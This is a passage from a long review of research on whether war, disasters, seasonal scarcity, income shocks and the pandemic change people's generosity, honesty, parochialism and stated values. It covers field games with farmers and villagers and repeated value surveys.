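The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found more participation in local groups and signs that people drew closer to their own side. They differ mainly about altruism, on which Barceló had far more evidence. He also looked more closely at hostility, which affects how to interpret participation in local groups, since their members may have organised against their former enemies.

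The measure closest to the definition of parochialism used here compares how people treat wartime enemies with how they treat their own group, sometimes by asking them to divide money with each. In the quasi-experimental studies, the effect on this measure was only 0.02. The evidence for parochial behaviour is therefore weaker than the evidence for hostile attitudes, though Barceló thinks this may be because there are few studies.

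Barceló also found little sign that the hostility faded, even though half of the studies measured outcomes at least 11 years after the violence. But lasting hostility could still reflect what people believe about the other side. Exposure to violence increased people's sense of threat from former enemies by 0.08. A woman who thinks the people across the river may attack again might refuse to share food with them even if she cares about their welfare as much as before. To tell whether people care less or only feel threatened, a researcher would need a game in which the recipient could not use the money to cause harm.

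### Conscripts and children in wartime

People who suffer violence in a war may have differed beforehand from people who escaped it. Militias may target community leaders, for example, who are likely to take part in more groups anyway. Kibris and Cesur (2022), in *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, avoided much of this problem by studying Turkish conscripts, whose exposure to armed conflict depended on circumstances beyond their control.

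The exposed men showed little sign of being more active in social or political life, which supports Barceló's doubts about cooperation. They were also more right-wing, more opposed to resolving the conflict peacefully and more hostile to minorities. The hostility goes beyond Barceló's findings, since he found little evidence that war makes people harsher towards groups that had no part in it.

Conscripts, however, serve far from home among other soldiers and may return to places the fighting never reached. Villagers whose school has burned down have a reason to work together that returning conscripts don't have. The Turkish results are therefore strong evidence about the effects of taking part in a conflict but weaker evidence about the effects of living through one.

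The effect of war may also depend on age. In an experiment with more than 1,000 children and adults in Georgia and Sierra Leone, greater exposure to war made people more inclined to share equally with their own group, but not with outsiders. The effect lasted, but only in people who were between about 7 and 20 years old during the war. Older adults showed no measurable change.

If this is right, war can shape values that are still forming but has little effect on settled ones. The early results from Sichuan fit this, since nine-year-olds became more generous and six-year-olds did not. But that change disappeared within three years. War may have a more lasting effect because it goes on longer, or because it gives people an enemy to unite against.

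### Why the results conflict

Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different outcomes. In Chile, people in areas hit by the earthquake returned less money in a trust game, while Dussaillant and Guzmán found that the earthquake had increased trust. A person can trust her neighbours more than before and still return less money because she has repairs to pay for.

The severity of a disaster may explain more. In Honduras, the economists Castillo and Carter used rainfall, which doesn't depend on how generous people are, to estimate how hard Hurricane Mitch had hit each community. Cooperation rose after moderate shocks and fell after extreme ones. They suggest that cooperation rose because people cooperate when they expect enough others to do so, and a manageable disaster can create that expectation across a whole community at once. An extreme disaster may destroy that expectation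 or leave people with nothing to contribute.

Severity can't be the whole explanation, because a survey by Rao and colleagues after the 2008 earthquake in China found that adults were more generous in the more devastated areas. This may be because the survey recorded people's answers to questions rather than what they did with real money. It may also be because devastated areas contain both people who have lost a great deal and people who have mostly seen others' losses, and the Vanuatu results suggest that these experiences have opposite effects.

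Aid probably matters as well. In Sri Lanka, generosity fell less among badly affected people who had received a lot of help, and in the 64-country study it fell most where safety nets were weak. Neither result proves that aid protects generosity, because places that deliver aid well tend to have other advantages. But if aid does protect it, two teams studying the same disaster could reach different conclusions because only one of them worked where relief had arrived.

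The identity of the recipient matters most after civil wars. In Tajikistan, people who had suffered in the civil war trusted others from their own village less. This may still be consistent with the finding that war draws groups together, because enemies in a civil war may have lived in the same village. Solidarity may have risen among people on the same side even though it fell within the village, so the result depends on which of these a researcher treats as the group.

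It is unclear how long these changes last. The children in Sichuan recovered within three years and the regional averages also returned to normal, but the Sri Lankan victims still gave less after seven years. One possible reason is that regional averages include many people who lost nothing, so an average could return to normal even if people who suffered heavy losses do not.

Finally, the population itself may change. Sawada and colleagues distinguish two versions of this problem. In selective exposure, the people exposed to the disaster already differed from the rest, perhaps because poorer families live on cheaper land near the sea. In selective migration, certain kinds of people leave afterwards. Death can have the same effect, particularly if the people who go back to rescue others are the most likely to drown.

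Suppose that in a village of 100 people, 50 would give away 30 points in a dictator game and 50 would give 10, for an average of 20. If 20 of the more generous people die or move away, the average among the remaining 80 falls to 17.5, although nobody has become less generous. If 20 of the less generous leave instead, it rises to 22.5. Shifts this large would be enough to produce a published result in either direction.

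Migration probably doesn't explain the Sri Lanka results, because the lender knew of only six clients out of about four thousand who had moved away in the year after the tsunami. Migration could matter more in the Katrina study, since people with money or relatives elsewhere may never have needed a shelter in Houston. The Vanuatu results can't come from a change in who was playing, because they compare the same 164 people, but they exclude anyone who died or left before the second round.

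## Experiments on shortage, hunger and stress

A disaster brings fear, injuries and relief workers along with shortage, so games played afterwards can't isolate the effect of shortage. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying farmers who depend on one main harvest. These farmers often run short in the months before it, but they still have the same homes and neighbours. Studies that had farmers play the same games before and after a harvest have found that they give away about as much in both seasons. But farmers may punish less and treat strangers differently when they are short.

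### Afghan farmers before and after the harvest

For *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, Bartoš ran two games with 207 male farmers from ten villages in northern Afghanistan. He visited in April 2013, when food stores were low, and again in October, after the harvest. In April, more of the men were in debt and they reported more stress. They had also been unable to work for about eight of the past 30 days, compared with about two in October.

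In the dictator game, one man divided 100 afghanis (about $2) between himself and an anonymous villager who started with nothing. The other game added an onlooker with 50 afghanis. The onlooker could pay 10 to reduce the giver's money by 30, or 20 to reduce it by 60, and got nothing in return. Onlookers stated in advance how they would respond to each possible gift.

| | Lean season | After harvest |
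|---|---|---|
| Average gift in the dictator game (afghanis) | 30 | 32 |
| Onlookers who would punish a gift of nothing | 62% | 94% |
| Smallest gift that onlookers would leave unpunished, on average (afghanis) | 14 | 30 |
| Onlookers who thought most others would punish a gift of nothing | 65% | 79% |
| Men who had done voluntary work in the past 30 days | 51% | 65% |

The difference in giving is small enough to be chance, but with only 68 givers, a lean-season fall of up to about a fifth is also possible. The fall in punishment is much too large to be chance.

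Bartoš lost 84 of his original players between the two seasons, mostly because they had left to find work. Their absence probably doesn't explain the results, since men who played in only one season behaved much like those who played in both.

The giving model can explain why gifts stayed level, because the giver's loss and the recipient's greater need can cancel out. Punishment uses up money the onlooker needs without feeding anyone, so a person with fixed values might give as much as before but punish less.

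Bartoš doubts that onlookers punished less because they were short of money. If they had, those whose own wealth had fallen most should have cut back most, and they did not. Punishment fell further in villages that the lean season had hit harder. He concludes that the village norm had changed, so that people excused a man who kept everything at a time when he might need it. That is plausible, but only 52 onlookers gave usable answers in both seasons, and a sample this small could easily miss an effect of personal wealth.

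Leniency protects people who can't afford to share, but it may also encourage selfishness in people who can. In other experiments, cooperation broke down over time when players could not punish. The Afghan results don't show whether sharing would continue if givers expected more leniency, because the givers seem not to have noticed the change. Bartoš estimates that onlookers would have punished 40 per cent of givers after the harvest and only 18 per cent in the lean season, yet slightly more than 70 per cent of givers expected to escape punishment in both seasons.

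The volunteering figures show that steady giving in a dictator game doesn't guarantee steady help in daily life. Everyone in the game receives money to share, but a farmer who is ill or has to look for work can't easily help to mend a neighbour's wall. Concern for others may have stayed the same between April and October even though people received less help.

### Neighbours and strangers

Two other teams varied who received the help. Boonmanunt and Meier (2020), in *The Effect of Financial Constraints on In-Group Bias*, studied 568 rice farmers in north-eastern Thailand. They randomly chose 24 villages to visit before the 2017 harvest and 24 to visit after it. Average monthly household income was about 11,500 baht ($350) before the harvest and 42,400 baht after. Half the farmers played with people from their own village and half with people from another.

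In one game, two players each had 40 baht, which they could keep or pass to the other player. Any money passed was doubled. Before the harvest, 47 per cent of farmers passed the money to someone from their own village and 39 per cent to an outsider. After the harvest, 52 and 38 per cent did. Farmers could also pay to punish people who kept their money. They spent slightly more on punishing outsiders than fellow villagers before the harvest (4.4 baht against 3.7) and clearly more after it (5.3 against 3.0).

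The gap between neighbours and strangers was statistically significant only after the harvest, but Boonmanunt and Meier report that its growth was not significant for either cooperation or punishment. The results therefore don't show that plenty made the farmers more parochial. The gap in cooperation grew by 6 percentage points, and with about 140 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a change of 15. In a dictator game, farmers gave about 4 baht more out of 100 to their own villagers in both seasons.

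The evidence from Guatemala is clearer. In *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism*, Aksoy and Palma (2019) tested the same people in one isolated village before and during the coffee harvest. Palma describes the results in *It's Not for the Money. Scammers Cheat Because They're Cheaters* (The Conversation). Each of 109 villagers rolled a die in a cup and reported the number. A five paid most and a six paid nothing. Nobody else saw the roll, so the researchers could not catch any individual lying. But an honest group should report a three, four or five about half the time.

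When the money was for themselves, villagers reported these high-paying numbers about 85 per cent of the time in both seasons. (AgriLife Today's *Cheater, cheater* (2019) gives about 90 per cent, also with no change.) When the money was for someone else in the village, they did so 75 per cent of the time in the lean season and 73 per cent during the harvest. When it was for a stranger from outside, they did so 70 per cent of the time in the lean season but 50 per cent during the harvest. In a dictator game, too, villagers favoured fellow villagers over outsiders only during the harvest.

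Palma believes that hardship made the villagers as concerned for outsiders as for friends. If so, this is a rare sign that scarcity widened people's concern for others. The giving model can't easily explain it, because nothing suggests that outsiders had become needier than neighbours. But the lean-season round came first, so by December the villagers had seen the game before and may have found lying for a stranger less worthwhile. A second village that played in the opposite order would have helped to separate the two explanations.

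Palma also suggested, based on the same results, that some people may be born with a tendency to cheat. The experiment can't support this, because it shows only that the group's average stayed the same. Nobody could identify the cheats, so different people may have lied in each season.

*Does Scarcity Reduce Cooperation* reports that farmers in Tanzania became less cooperative when food was short. They made fewer investments that would benefit both players but that they might lose if the partner kept the money. Some farmers had no savings and ate less before the harvest, so their shortage may have been more severe than in studies where only cash ran low. The farmers were probably avoiding risk more than becoming less kind, since someone who is already skipping meals has good reason to avoid a gamble, even with a partner he likes.

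### When income falls without warning

*Hitting Rock Bottom* (Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) studied an unexpected loss, unlike a lean season, which people can expect and prepare for. Covid-19 happened to arrive between the two waves of a survey of 5,664 Kenyans. Researchers had randomly divided the sample into these waves nearly two decades earlier. The first wave finished in February 2020, and the second ran from October 2020 to October 2021. Median earnings were 51 per cent lower in the second wave, but people in it reported no worse health.

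Each person silently chose heads or tails, saw five coins on a screen, and then said which side they had chosen. Every coin showing that side paid 40 shillings. If everyone had been honest, half would have named the side that paid more, but 71.6 per cent did so before the crisis and 86.1 per cent during it. Half of the people willing to lie would have picked the better side by luck, so the researchers doubled the excess over 50 per cent to estimate how many were willing. Their estimate rose from 43 to 72 per cent.

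The loss of income is a likely cause. Earnings fell more than twice as much in towns as in the countryside, and cheating rose by 38 percentage points in towns and 19 in the countryside. Some people answered questions about their savings and debts just before the game, which increased cheating during the crisis but had no effect before the crisis.

Alfonsi and colleagues set out to learn whether hardship undermines preferences for honesty, but their own model explains the increase without any change in those preferences. In the model, a person with income Y lies to gain an amount B if

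U(Y + B) − U(Y) ≥ C(τ, L)

The left-hand side is the extra utility from the money, which is greater for a poorer person. C is the psychological cost of lying. It rises with τ, the person's dislike of lying, and falls with L, the share of other people the person believes are cheating. A crisis can therefore increase cheating by lowering Y or raising L, without changing τ.

A rough calculation suggests that halving people's income would explain only part of the increase. If utility is the logarithm of income, with no subsistence level, halving a person's income has the same effect as doubling what he or she can gain by lying. The crisis had a much larger effect than that. During the crisis, 55 per cent of people cheated when they could gain only 40 shillings. Before it, a similar share (56 per cent) did so only when they could gain 200.

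Allowing for a subsistence level can close the gap. If people need 730 shillings a month before they can spare anything, a fall in median monthly income from 2,000 to 984 cuts what they can spare from 1,270 to 254. This fivefold fall has the same effect as a fivefold increase in the stake. But I chose 730 to fit the result, so this shows only that a fixed dislike of lying is possible.

 

A weaker dislike of lying, or a growing belief that everyone else was cheating, would fit equally well.

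Cheating may have kept rising, to more than 90 per cent by the end of the survey, because people felt less ashamed of lying as they came to believe that more of the others were doing it. Alfonsi and colleagues did not measure these beliefs. Word may also have spread that nobody could detect a lie in the game, although that could have happened just as easily in the year before the crisis, when cheating was stable. The survey ended in October 2021, so it can't show whether people became more honest again once their incomes recovered.

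Cheating did not vary with the farming season among the Kenyan farmers surveyed before the crisis. *Does poverty negate the impact of social norms on cheating?* (Boonmanunt, Kajackaite and Meier, 2020) tested rice farmers in Thailand and also found no difference between seasons. A shortage may need to be large, long or unexpected before it makes people less honest.

### Hunger and reminders of scarcity

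Researchers can create a shortage in a laboratory by giving some participants less money, asking them to skip meals or reminding them of things they lack. A meta-analysis combined 44 published and unpublished studies of how scarcity affects unethical economic behaviour, with 6,921 participants in all. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Type of scarcity | Increase in unethical behaviour |
|---|---|
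| Physiological, such as hunger or thirst | 0.39 |
| Reminders of scarcity | 0.32 |
| Financial | 0.24 |
| Low social class | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen hungry person would behave less ethically than a randomly chosen well-fed one about 61 per cent of the time. The first three effects are modest but hard to dismiss as chance, and they held up when the researchers allowed for publication bias. The last effect is close to zero.

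Not every experiment agrees with these averages. Børsting and colleagues (2024), for instance, found that resource constraints made people behave more ethically.

The laboratory results seem to conflict with the lean-season studies, in which people cheated for themselves equally often in both seasons. One reason may be that farmers have had years to get used to shortage, whereas a student who has missed lunch has not. In Guatemala, cheating also had little room to increase, because villagers already reported high-paying numbers 85 per cent of the time.

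The effect of scarcity on lying also seems to depend on who benefits. *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour* (Civai, Elbaek and Capraro, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which reminders of scarcity increased cheating only when it helped a person's own group. The Guatemalan villagers, by contrast, lied more for outsiders when they were short, but no more than usual for their neighbours. Lying for an outsider is dishonest but also prosocial, because a stranger gets the money, so it could count as evidence that scarcity makes people worse or that it makes them kinder.

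Findings on prosocial behaviour are also mixed. Civai and colleagues cite some studies in which scarcity promoted it and others in which scarcity hindered it. Laboratory shortages are also mild. Experiments on students who have gone without breakfast but know that lunch is coming reveal little about a parent who doesn't know when the family will next eat.

### Lasting poverty

The near-zero effect of social class in the meta-analysis gives little support to the very old idea that poverty makes people dishonest. Palma also cites a study of 23 countries in which people cheated at about the same rates in rich and poor countries. Alfonsi and colleagues quote an early version of the idea, Aristotle's remark that poverty is "the parent of revolution and crime".

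Kenya is an exception, because even before the crisis, people from poorer households cheated more than those from richer ones, including when the researchers allowed for education and other differences. One explanation is that the sums were large for them. The top prize was about one and a half times an average day's household earnings per person, while many laboratory studies offer students small sums. If need affects cheating only when the prize could relieve that need, games with small prizes will not show the effect. Poorer Kenyans might then cheat more even though they dislike dishonesty as much as richer Kenyans do.

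Studies of generosity and social class also disagree. Some early psychological experiments found that lower-class people were more helpful and that upper-class people behaved less ethically. A later study of a large, representative Dutch sample found that the relationship varied with the behaviour studied and the definition of class. Civai and colleagues describe a large cross-cultural study in which people who placed themselves lower on the social ladder scored higher on measures of morality and willingness to help. But these measures were self-reported, and people who rely on their neighbours have more reason to want to seem helpful.

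All of these studies compare different people, so something other than poverty could explain the results. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, reduced this problem by studying 120 herders in southern Namibia who shared a language, a religion and a way of life. Some lived where the land produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and others where it produced less than 100. The difference came mainly from the soil, and herders needed permission to settle on better land.

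The herders played a public goods game and a game in which they could pay to destroy part of another player's earnings. Cooperation was similar in the two areas, but a third of all the herders chose to destroy earnings, and they did so twice as often where pasture was poor. If half of the players came from each area, the rates were about 22 per cent in the area with better pasture and 44 per cent in the other.

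This result is harder to reconcile with fixed values than the earlier ones. Having less money should make people less willing to pay to hurt someone. The recipient's need can't explain it either, since people in the poorer area needed their earnings more. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people who compete for grass worry more about falling behind. That could be a change in values, in which a neighbour's gain comes to feel like a loss. It could also be a habit carried into the game from daily life, where it is sensible because a neighbour with more money can buy more goats to graze the same land.

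However, the herders who destroyed other people's earnings also tended to contribute more to the public good. A researcher who had run only one of the two games would have formed a very different view of the herders.

### Stress, attention and careless choices

Scarcity may also change behaviour by making people worse at choosing. Psychologists who study a "scarcity mindset" claim that people who are short of something fix their attention on it and think more about trade-offs, and that worry uses up mental capacity they need for other things. For example, a shopper short of money may look only at prices and miss a discount. According to Civai and colleagues, a critical review by de Bruijn and Antonides (2022) found that the evidence mostly supports this theory but is mixed, particularly on whether worry uses up mental capacity.

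If worry only made choices less reliable, they should become more random. One sign of this in the Afghan game would be an onlooker punishing a gift of 30 afghanis but letting a gift of 10 pass. Eleven of the 71 onlookers gave inconsistent answers in the lean season, compared with eight after the harvest. That much carelessness can't explain why so many fewer of them punished a gift of nothing.

The Kenyan results are even harder to explain this way. People who answered carelessly would name each side of the coin about equally often, bringing the share who named the better side closer to 50 per cent, but during the crisis that share moved further away. Reports from the Guatemalan villagers who rolled for strangers also moved away from chance, from 50 per cent in the time of plenty to 70 per cent in the lean season. In all three cases, people seem to have been pursuing something different,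 or weighing the same things differently, rather than choosing at random.

These tests are limited because the researchers in Afghanistan explained the games slowly and let people practise, which would hide much of the effect of tiredness or worry. A mother with a sick child and an empty store cupboard has to decide what to do without practising first.

Narrowed attention is a different kind of mistake, because it shifts choices in a consistent direction. A man preoccupied with debt may give his neighbour nothing because he forgets that the neighbour is short of money too. A reminder should then restore his giving. In Thailand, however, reminders of what people ought to do had less influence on cheating when farmers were short of money. The farmers may have been too preoccupied to take the reminders in, or they may have noticed them and needed the money more. Only in the second case would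 they have weighed honesty against money and chosen the money.

Stress affects people differently. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it led some people to hoard and others to donate, depending on their personality and culture. Researchers disagree about whether people are more generous when they act on impulse or when they stop to think. If stress makes people fall back on habit, it may make those who are used to sharing more generous and those who are used to looking after themselves less so. Their behaviour under stress would then show their habits, which are not always what they would choose on reflection.

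### A framework for the mixed results

Civai and colleagues propose a two-step framework to explain why scarcity has such different effects. In the first step, scarcity draws attention to the missing resource and makes people rely more on mental shortcuts. In the second, other factors determine what those shortcuts lead them to do. Some are lasting, such as a person's empathy or a society's inequality. Others are temporary, such as guilt, compassion or expectations of other people, and scarcity can change these directly.

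The most useful prediction is that scarcity will make people more prosocial if helping others could restore what they lack. During Covid-19 lockdowns, people who mainly missed company cooperated more in a public goods game than people who mainly missed their freedom, and were more willing to stay indoors to shorten the lockdown for everyone. On this account, cooperating could restore company but required giving up still more freedom. However, the people who missed company may already have been more sociable and cooperative, so the comparison doesn't show that scarcity caused the difference.

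The framework also predicts when people will favour their own group. In close-knit farming communities, where everyone faces the same lean season, people benefit from being generous and forgiving because anyone may need help next. In more divided societies, people expect less in return from outsiders and so keep more for their own group. Some laboratory results fit this prediction. People who felt short of money gave more to local charities than to international ones, and white Americans under scarcity shared less with Black people.

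Among the field studies, the Afghan and Guatemalan results fit the prediction reasonably well. The Thai results add little support, because the change in parochialism was not statistically significant. The Namibian results count against it, because herders with less pasture were more spiteful even though they lived in a uniform community and shared the same hardship. The Vanuatu results also count against it, because villagers favoured their own group more after the cyclone. A defender of the prediction could reply that poor pasture lasts for generations and that a cyclone harms some households far more than others, so neither resembles a lean season that everyone expects to end.

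That reply may be right, but with so many factors that could make people kinder or more selfish under scarcity, the framework can explain almost any finding after the fact, much as Stigler and Becker's hidden prices could. The framework also has difficulty explaining the simplest finding from the lean-season studies, that giving in the dictator game stayed about the same in Afghanistan and Thailand. If scarcity reliably changes how people think, something must have cancelled out the effect on giving in both places.

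A fairer test would state its predictions in advance. Researchers could visit the same villages in both seasons and tell some players, chosen at random, that their partner will later have a chance to repay them. If the framework is right, the prospect of repayment should raise giving by a larger amount in the lean season than after the harvest. If people give more in the lean season even to partners who can never repay them, they are probably responding to need, or have come to care more.

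A clear change in behaviour can be easy to misread. Civai and colleagues describe research in which people who thought vaccines were scarce became less willing to be vaccinated. They probably wanted to leave the doses for those who needed them more, but their reluctance could look like indifference to their own health or to the people they might infect.

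## Repeated measurements of the same people

The most direct way to find out whether hardship changes people is to measure the same people before and after it, as in the Vanuatu cyclone study. Lasting differences between people then can't explain the result. But people give different answers on different days even when nothing has happened to them, so a researcher who finds that a fifth of villagers changed their answer after a flood needs to know how many would have changed it anyway.

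### Changes of mind without a shock

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as the years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 choices in each of three to five sessions over at most two weeks. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people would not recognise them.

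On average, the 404 participants departed from their usual answer to a case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. The researchers measured this "response stability" by counting how often each person gave his or her usual answer. Two answers from the same person will differ more often than that. Someone who gives the usual answer 90 per cent of the time will depart from it in exactly one of two answers 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18). If everyone in a village were like this, and a researcher asked them one question before a flood and again after it, nearly a fifth would seem to have changed their minds even if the flood had no effect.

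People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly split. A standard model of choice explains why. It gives each patient a score by adding up the features, weighted by how much the participant seems to care about each, and assumes that

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = score of A − score of B

where P(A) is the probability of choosing patient A. If A scores 2 points more than B, the participant chooses A 88 per cent of the time. If the gap is 0.2, the figure is 55 per cent. The participant's values are the same in both cases, but the second decision is closer.

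Hardship probably makes close decisions more common. A family with a full granary can give away a bowl of rice with little thought, while one with two weeks' food left may be torn. Its giving could become erratic even if its values have not changed and nothing has impaired its judgement.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions, beyond what chance would produce. This "model stability" fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some disagreement between models is unavoidable, because 60 inconsistent answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely. But that imprecision is the same whether the sessions are two or ten days apart, so the decline suggests that some people's priorities drifted, or that they grew tired of the task.

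AI systems also predicted unstable people less accurately, with error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was largest for one kind of model trained on each person separately and smallest for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, which predicted all groups less well. Errors for the unstable participants also tended to grow with time since training. Part of the extra error is inevitable, since no system can predict an arbitrary answer. The rest may come from real changes of mind, but choices alone don't show which changes were real. For example, some participants came to rely on fewer features, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them.

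These figures are only a rough baseline for studies of hardship. The researchers recruited 1,410 people but kept only those who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions, and this group was probably more careful than most. On the other hand, most people have never had to allocate a kidney, and they may be steadier about more familiar choices, such as whether to feed a neighbour.

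### Farmers in Guatemala and players in Spain

Castillo and Hernandez (2025), in *Persistence of Individual and Social Preferences in Rural Settings*, followed 1,262 small farming households in the highlands of Guatemala through the Covid-19 pandemic. They interviewed the head of each household in late 2019 and again in the middle of 2020, 2021 and 2022. Nearly all the households lived in communities that restricted entry or exit, in some cases for a year.

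Willingness to take risks rose from 4.5 on a ten-point scale to about 6.4 in 2020 and 2021, then fell to 5.0 in 2022. Distrust of other people rose from 3.0 to about 3.5 on a four-point scale and stayed there. The belief that others would not help stayed close to 3 in 2020 but reached 3.4 by 2022. The questions about distrust and help measure what people expect of others, not how much they care about others.

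The interviewers visited in person in 2019 and telephoned in later years. Distrust jumped when the method changed and then stayed level, as it would if people were more guarded on the phone. But the change in method can't explain why distrust in 2020 rose more in municipalities with more infections, why willingness to take risks returned to normal, or why people's expectations of help kept falling from one phone survey to the next.

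Two tropical storms struck in November 2020, and 43 per cent of the households reported severe damage, mainly to their crops. The answers from these households changed no differently from those of the others. Castillo and Hernandez think the pandemic may have overshadowed the storms. The result also suggests that a shortage of food or money was not the main reason people lost trust in one another.

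An experiment in Spain found less change, though it did not follow the same people. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* compares 286 people who played a game in 2018 with 293 new players from the same population in June 2020. Every day for 28 days, players in groups of six received 100 points each and decided how many to contribute towards a target of 300. If a group missed the target, its members had a 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything they had kept.

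Players contributed 49.6 points on average in 2018 and 50.4 in 2020. Groups reached the target 62 per cent of the time in 2018 and 63 per cent in 2020. In 2020, players were slightly better at judging what others would contribute and what others thought they should contribute. An average of 50 points is enough to reach the target, so players had little reason to contribute more, but they could have contributed less.

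The averages combine two opposite changes. Compared with 2018, groups that began with the lower risk reached the target 13 percentage points more often, and groups that began with the higher risk reached it 10 points less often. The researchers had not predicted this. They suggest that people had learned during the pandemic to relax once a danger eased, but they had no data to test the idea.

### What it means for values to be stable

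Psychologists also ask people about their values directly, usually with Schwartz's scheme. It sorts ten values into four groups and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one meets often) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement and power |
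| Conservation | Security, conformity and tradition |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism |

A common questionnaire describes a series of people, such as a woman who wants a strong state that can defend its citizens, and respondents rate how much each one is like them on a six-point scale.

Values can be stable in one sense and not in another. Suppose three women rate the importance of caring for others at 5, 4 and 3 before a flood, and at 4, 3 and 2 after it. The average has fallen, but each woman keeps her rank among the three. If the later ratings are instead 3, 4 and 5, the average is the same, but the ranks have reversed. A woman's own priorities can also stay in the same order while her ratings change, for example if her ratings for caring and for security both fall by one point.

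Potocan and Nedelko (2023), in *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19*, found this last pattern in the averages for 85 business students in Slovenia. Ratings of all four groups of values fell during lockdown, but self-transcendence still came first and self-enhancement last. Afterwards, the ratings moved back towards their earlier levels. A fall like this might not alter anyone's choices, because choosing between two goals depends on their relative importance. Many researchers subtract each person's average rating before comparing values, which would remove a uniform fall from the data.

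In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, Vecchione (2022) surveyed 187 people in July 2020, when infections were low, and again in November, during a severe second wave. Average scores hardly changed. People also mostly kept their rank relative to one another, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between the two surveys, where 1 would mean that nobody's relative position had changed. But some people's values changed much more than others', even after a correction for measurement error.

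The 44 people whose finances had worsened since the pandemic began were more likely than the rest to attach more importance to conservation values. There was no detectable difference between the two groups in how their self-transcendence values changed. This is one of the few direct tests of whether losing money alters how much people say they care about others, but 44 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

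### Values in the pandemic and the financial crisis

*Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) has the best baseline, because the researchers had surveyed Australians in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found their values stable. By April 2020, conservation values had become more important and openness to change less important. By the end of the year, openness had recovered, but self-transcendence had fallen. All these changes were larger among people who worried about the virus.

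The fall in self-transcendence is the clearest sign in these surveys that a crisis can reduce how much people say they care about others. The researchers, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggested that people had become preoccupied with their own survival, or that physical distancing had made them emotionally distant. Neither explanation involves scarcity, and Australia had few infections at the time, so it is unclear whether a shortage of food or money would have the same effect.

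*Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* (Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 215 people nine months before the first lockdown, then two and four weeks into it. Security and caring for others had become more important after two weeks, but these increases had faded by the fourth week. Tolerance and concern for nature stayed higher. Together, the Polish and Australian results resemble the pattern after natural disasters, in which people help each other at first and then withdraw, but they come from different countries and questionnaires.

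Conservatism also rose in Austria over the first year of the pandemic, according to the University of Salzburg's *Changing Values* (2021). *Basic human values during the COVID-19 outbreak* found that people in France rated conservation values higher during lockdown than in their usual lives. However, they gave both ratings during the lockdown, so they may have misjudged how they usually felt.

War and terrorism have had similar effects. According to *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, security became more important to young Finns after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but soon returned to its earlier level. During the 2006 war with Lebanon, young Israelis put more weight on security, tradition and power, and less on benevolence and universalism.

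The 2008 financial crisis is closer to a test of scarcity. *Changes in Young Europeans' Values During the Global Financial Crisis* (Sortheix, Parker and colleagues, 2019) compared surveys of 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries between 2002 and 2014. After the crisis, benevolence was 0.25 standard deviations higher, while universalism had not changed. The gap between the two widened, much as it would under parochialism, but young people seem to have cared more about those close to them without caring less about outsiders.

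Each survey questioned different people, so the results show how the average young European changed but not how any individual did. Anything else that altered young people's lives around 2009 would also look like an effect of the crisis. The results hardly changed when the researchers controlled for unemployment and how people felt about their household income, so personal hardship was probably not the main cause.

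Benevolence rose more in countries that spent heavily on welfare. Universalism rose slightly in those countries and fell slightly in countries that spent little. Neither difference was clearly significant in both statistical models. The pattern for universalism fits the earlier finding from 64 countries that disasters reduced prosociality most where people had the least protection.

### Scarcity in youth

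The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that scarcity shapes values mainly in youth. He hypothesized that people give priority to whatever is in short supply, and that their basic values reflect the conditions in which they grew up. People who were poor as children should therefore keep valuing economic security after they become comfortable. Their children, who take food and safety for granted, should care more about autonomy and self-expression. A society's values would then change slowly, as younger generations replace older ones.

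Inglehart asked people to choose between national goals. He called those who chose "maintaining order" and "fighting rising prices" materialists, and those who chose "giving the people more say" and "freedom of speech" postmaterialists. In surveys of Western Europe from 1970 onwards, younger generations were more postmaterialist than older ones. The gaps largely persisted as people aged, so aging alone can't explain them.

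Critics offered other explanations. Younger Europeans had also spent longer in school, and Raymond Duch and Michael Taylor argued that education mattered more than childhood prosperity. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out that the list of goals mentioned prices but not jobs. When unemployment replaced inflation as the main economic worry in the early 1980s, people anxious about work had no suitable goal to choose. Some picked a postmaterialist one and so appeared to care less about the economy.

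Answers to the question about prices also depend on circumstances as well as values. A man may want his government to fight rising prices only while prices are rising, even though he cares about the same things afterward. Changing circumstances don't explain lasting gaps between generations as easily. But the surveys compare people by year of birth, so they don't show that those who went hungry as children differ from others of the same age.

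### How large the changes are

Most of these effects are small compared with the ordinary variation in people's answers. In the Polish study, the average rating for personal security rose from 4.85 to 4.96, or about 0.15 standard deviations. In Italy, a correlation of about 0.75 between surveys implies that individual scores typically moved up or down by about 0.7 standard deviations in 100 days (√(2 × (1 − 0.75)) ≈ 0.7), while the averages barely changed. Some of that movement was probably real, but much of it must have been noise, because the questionnaire was short.

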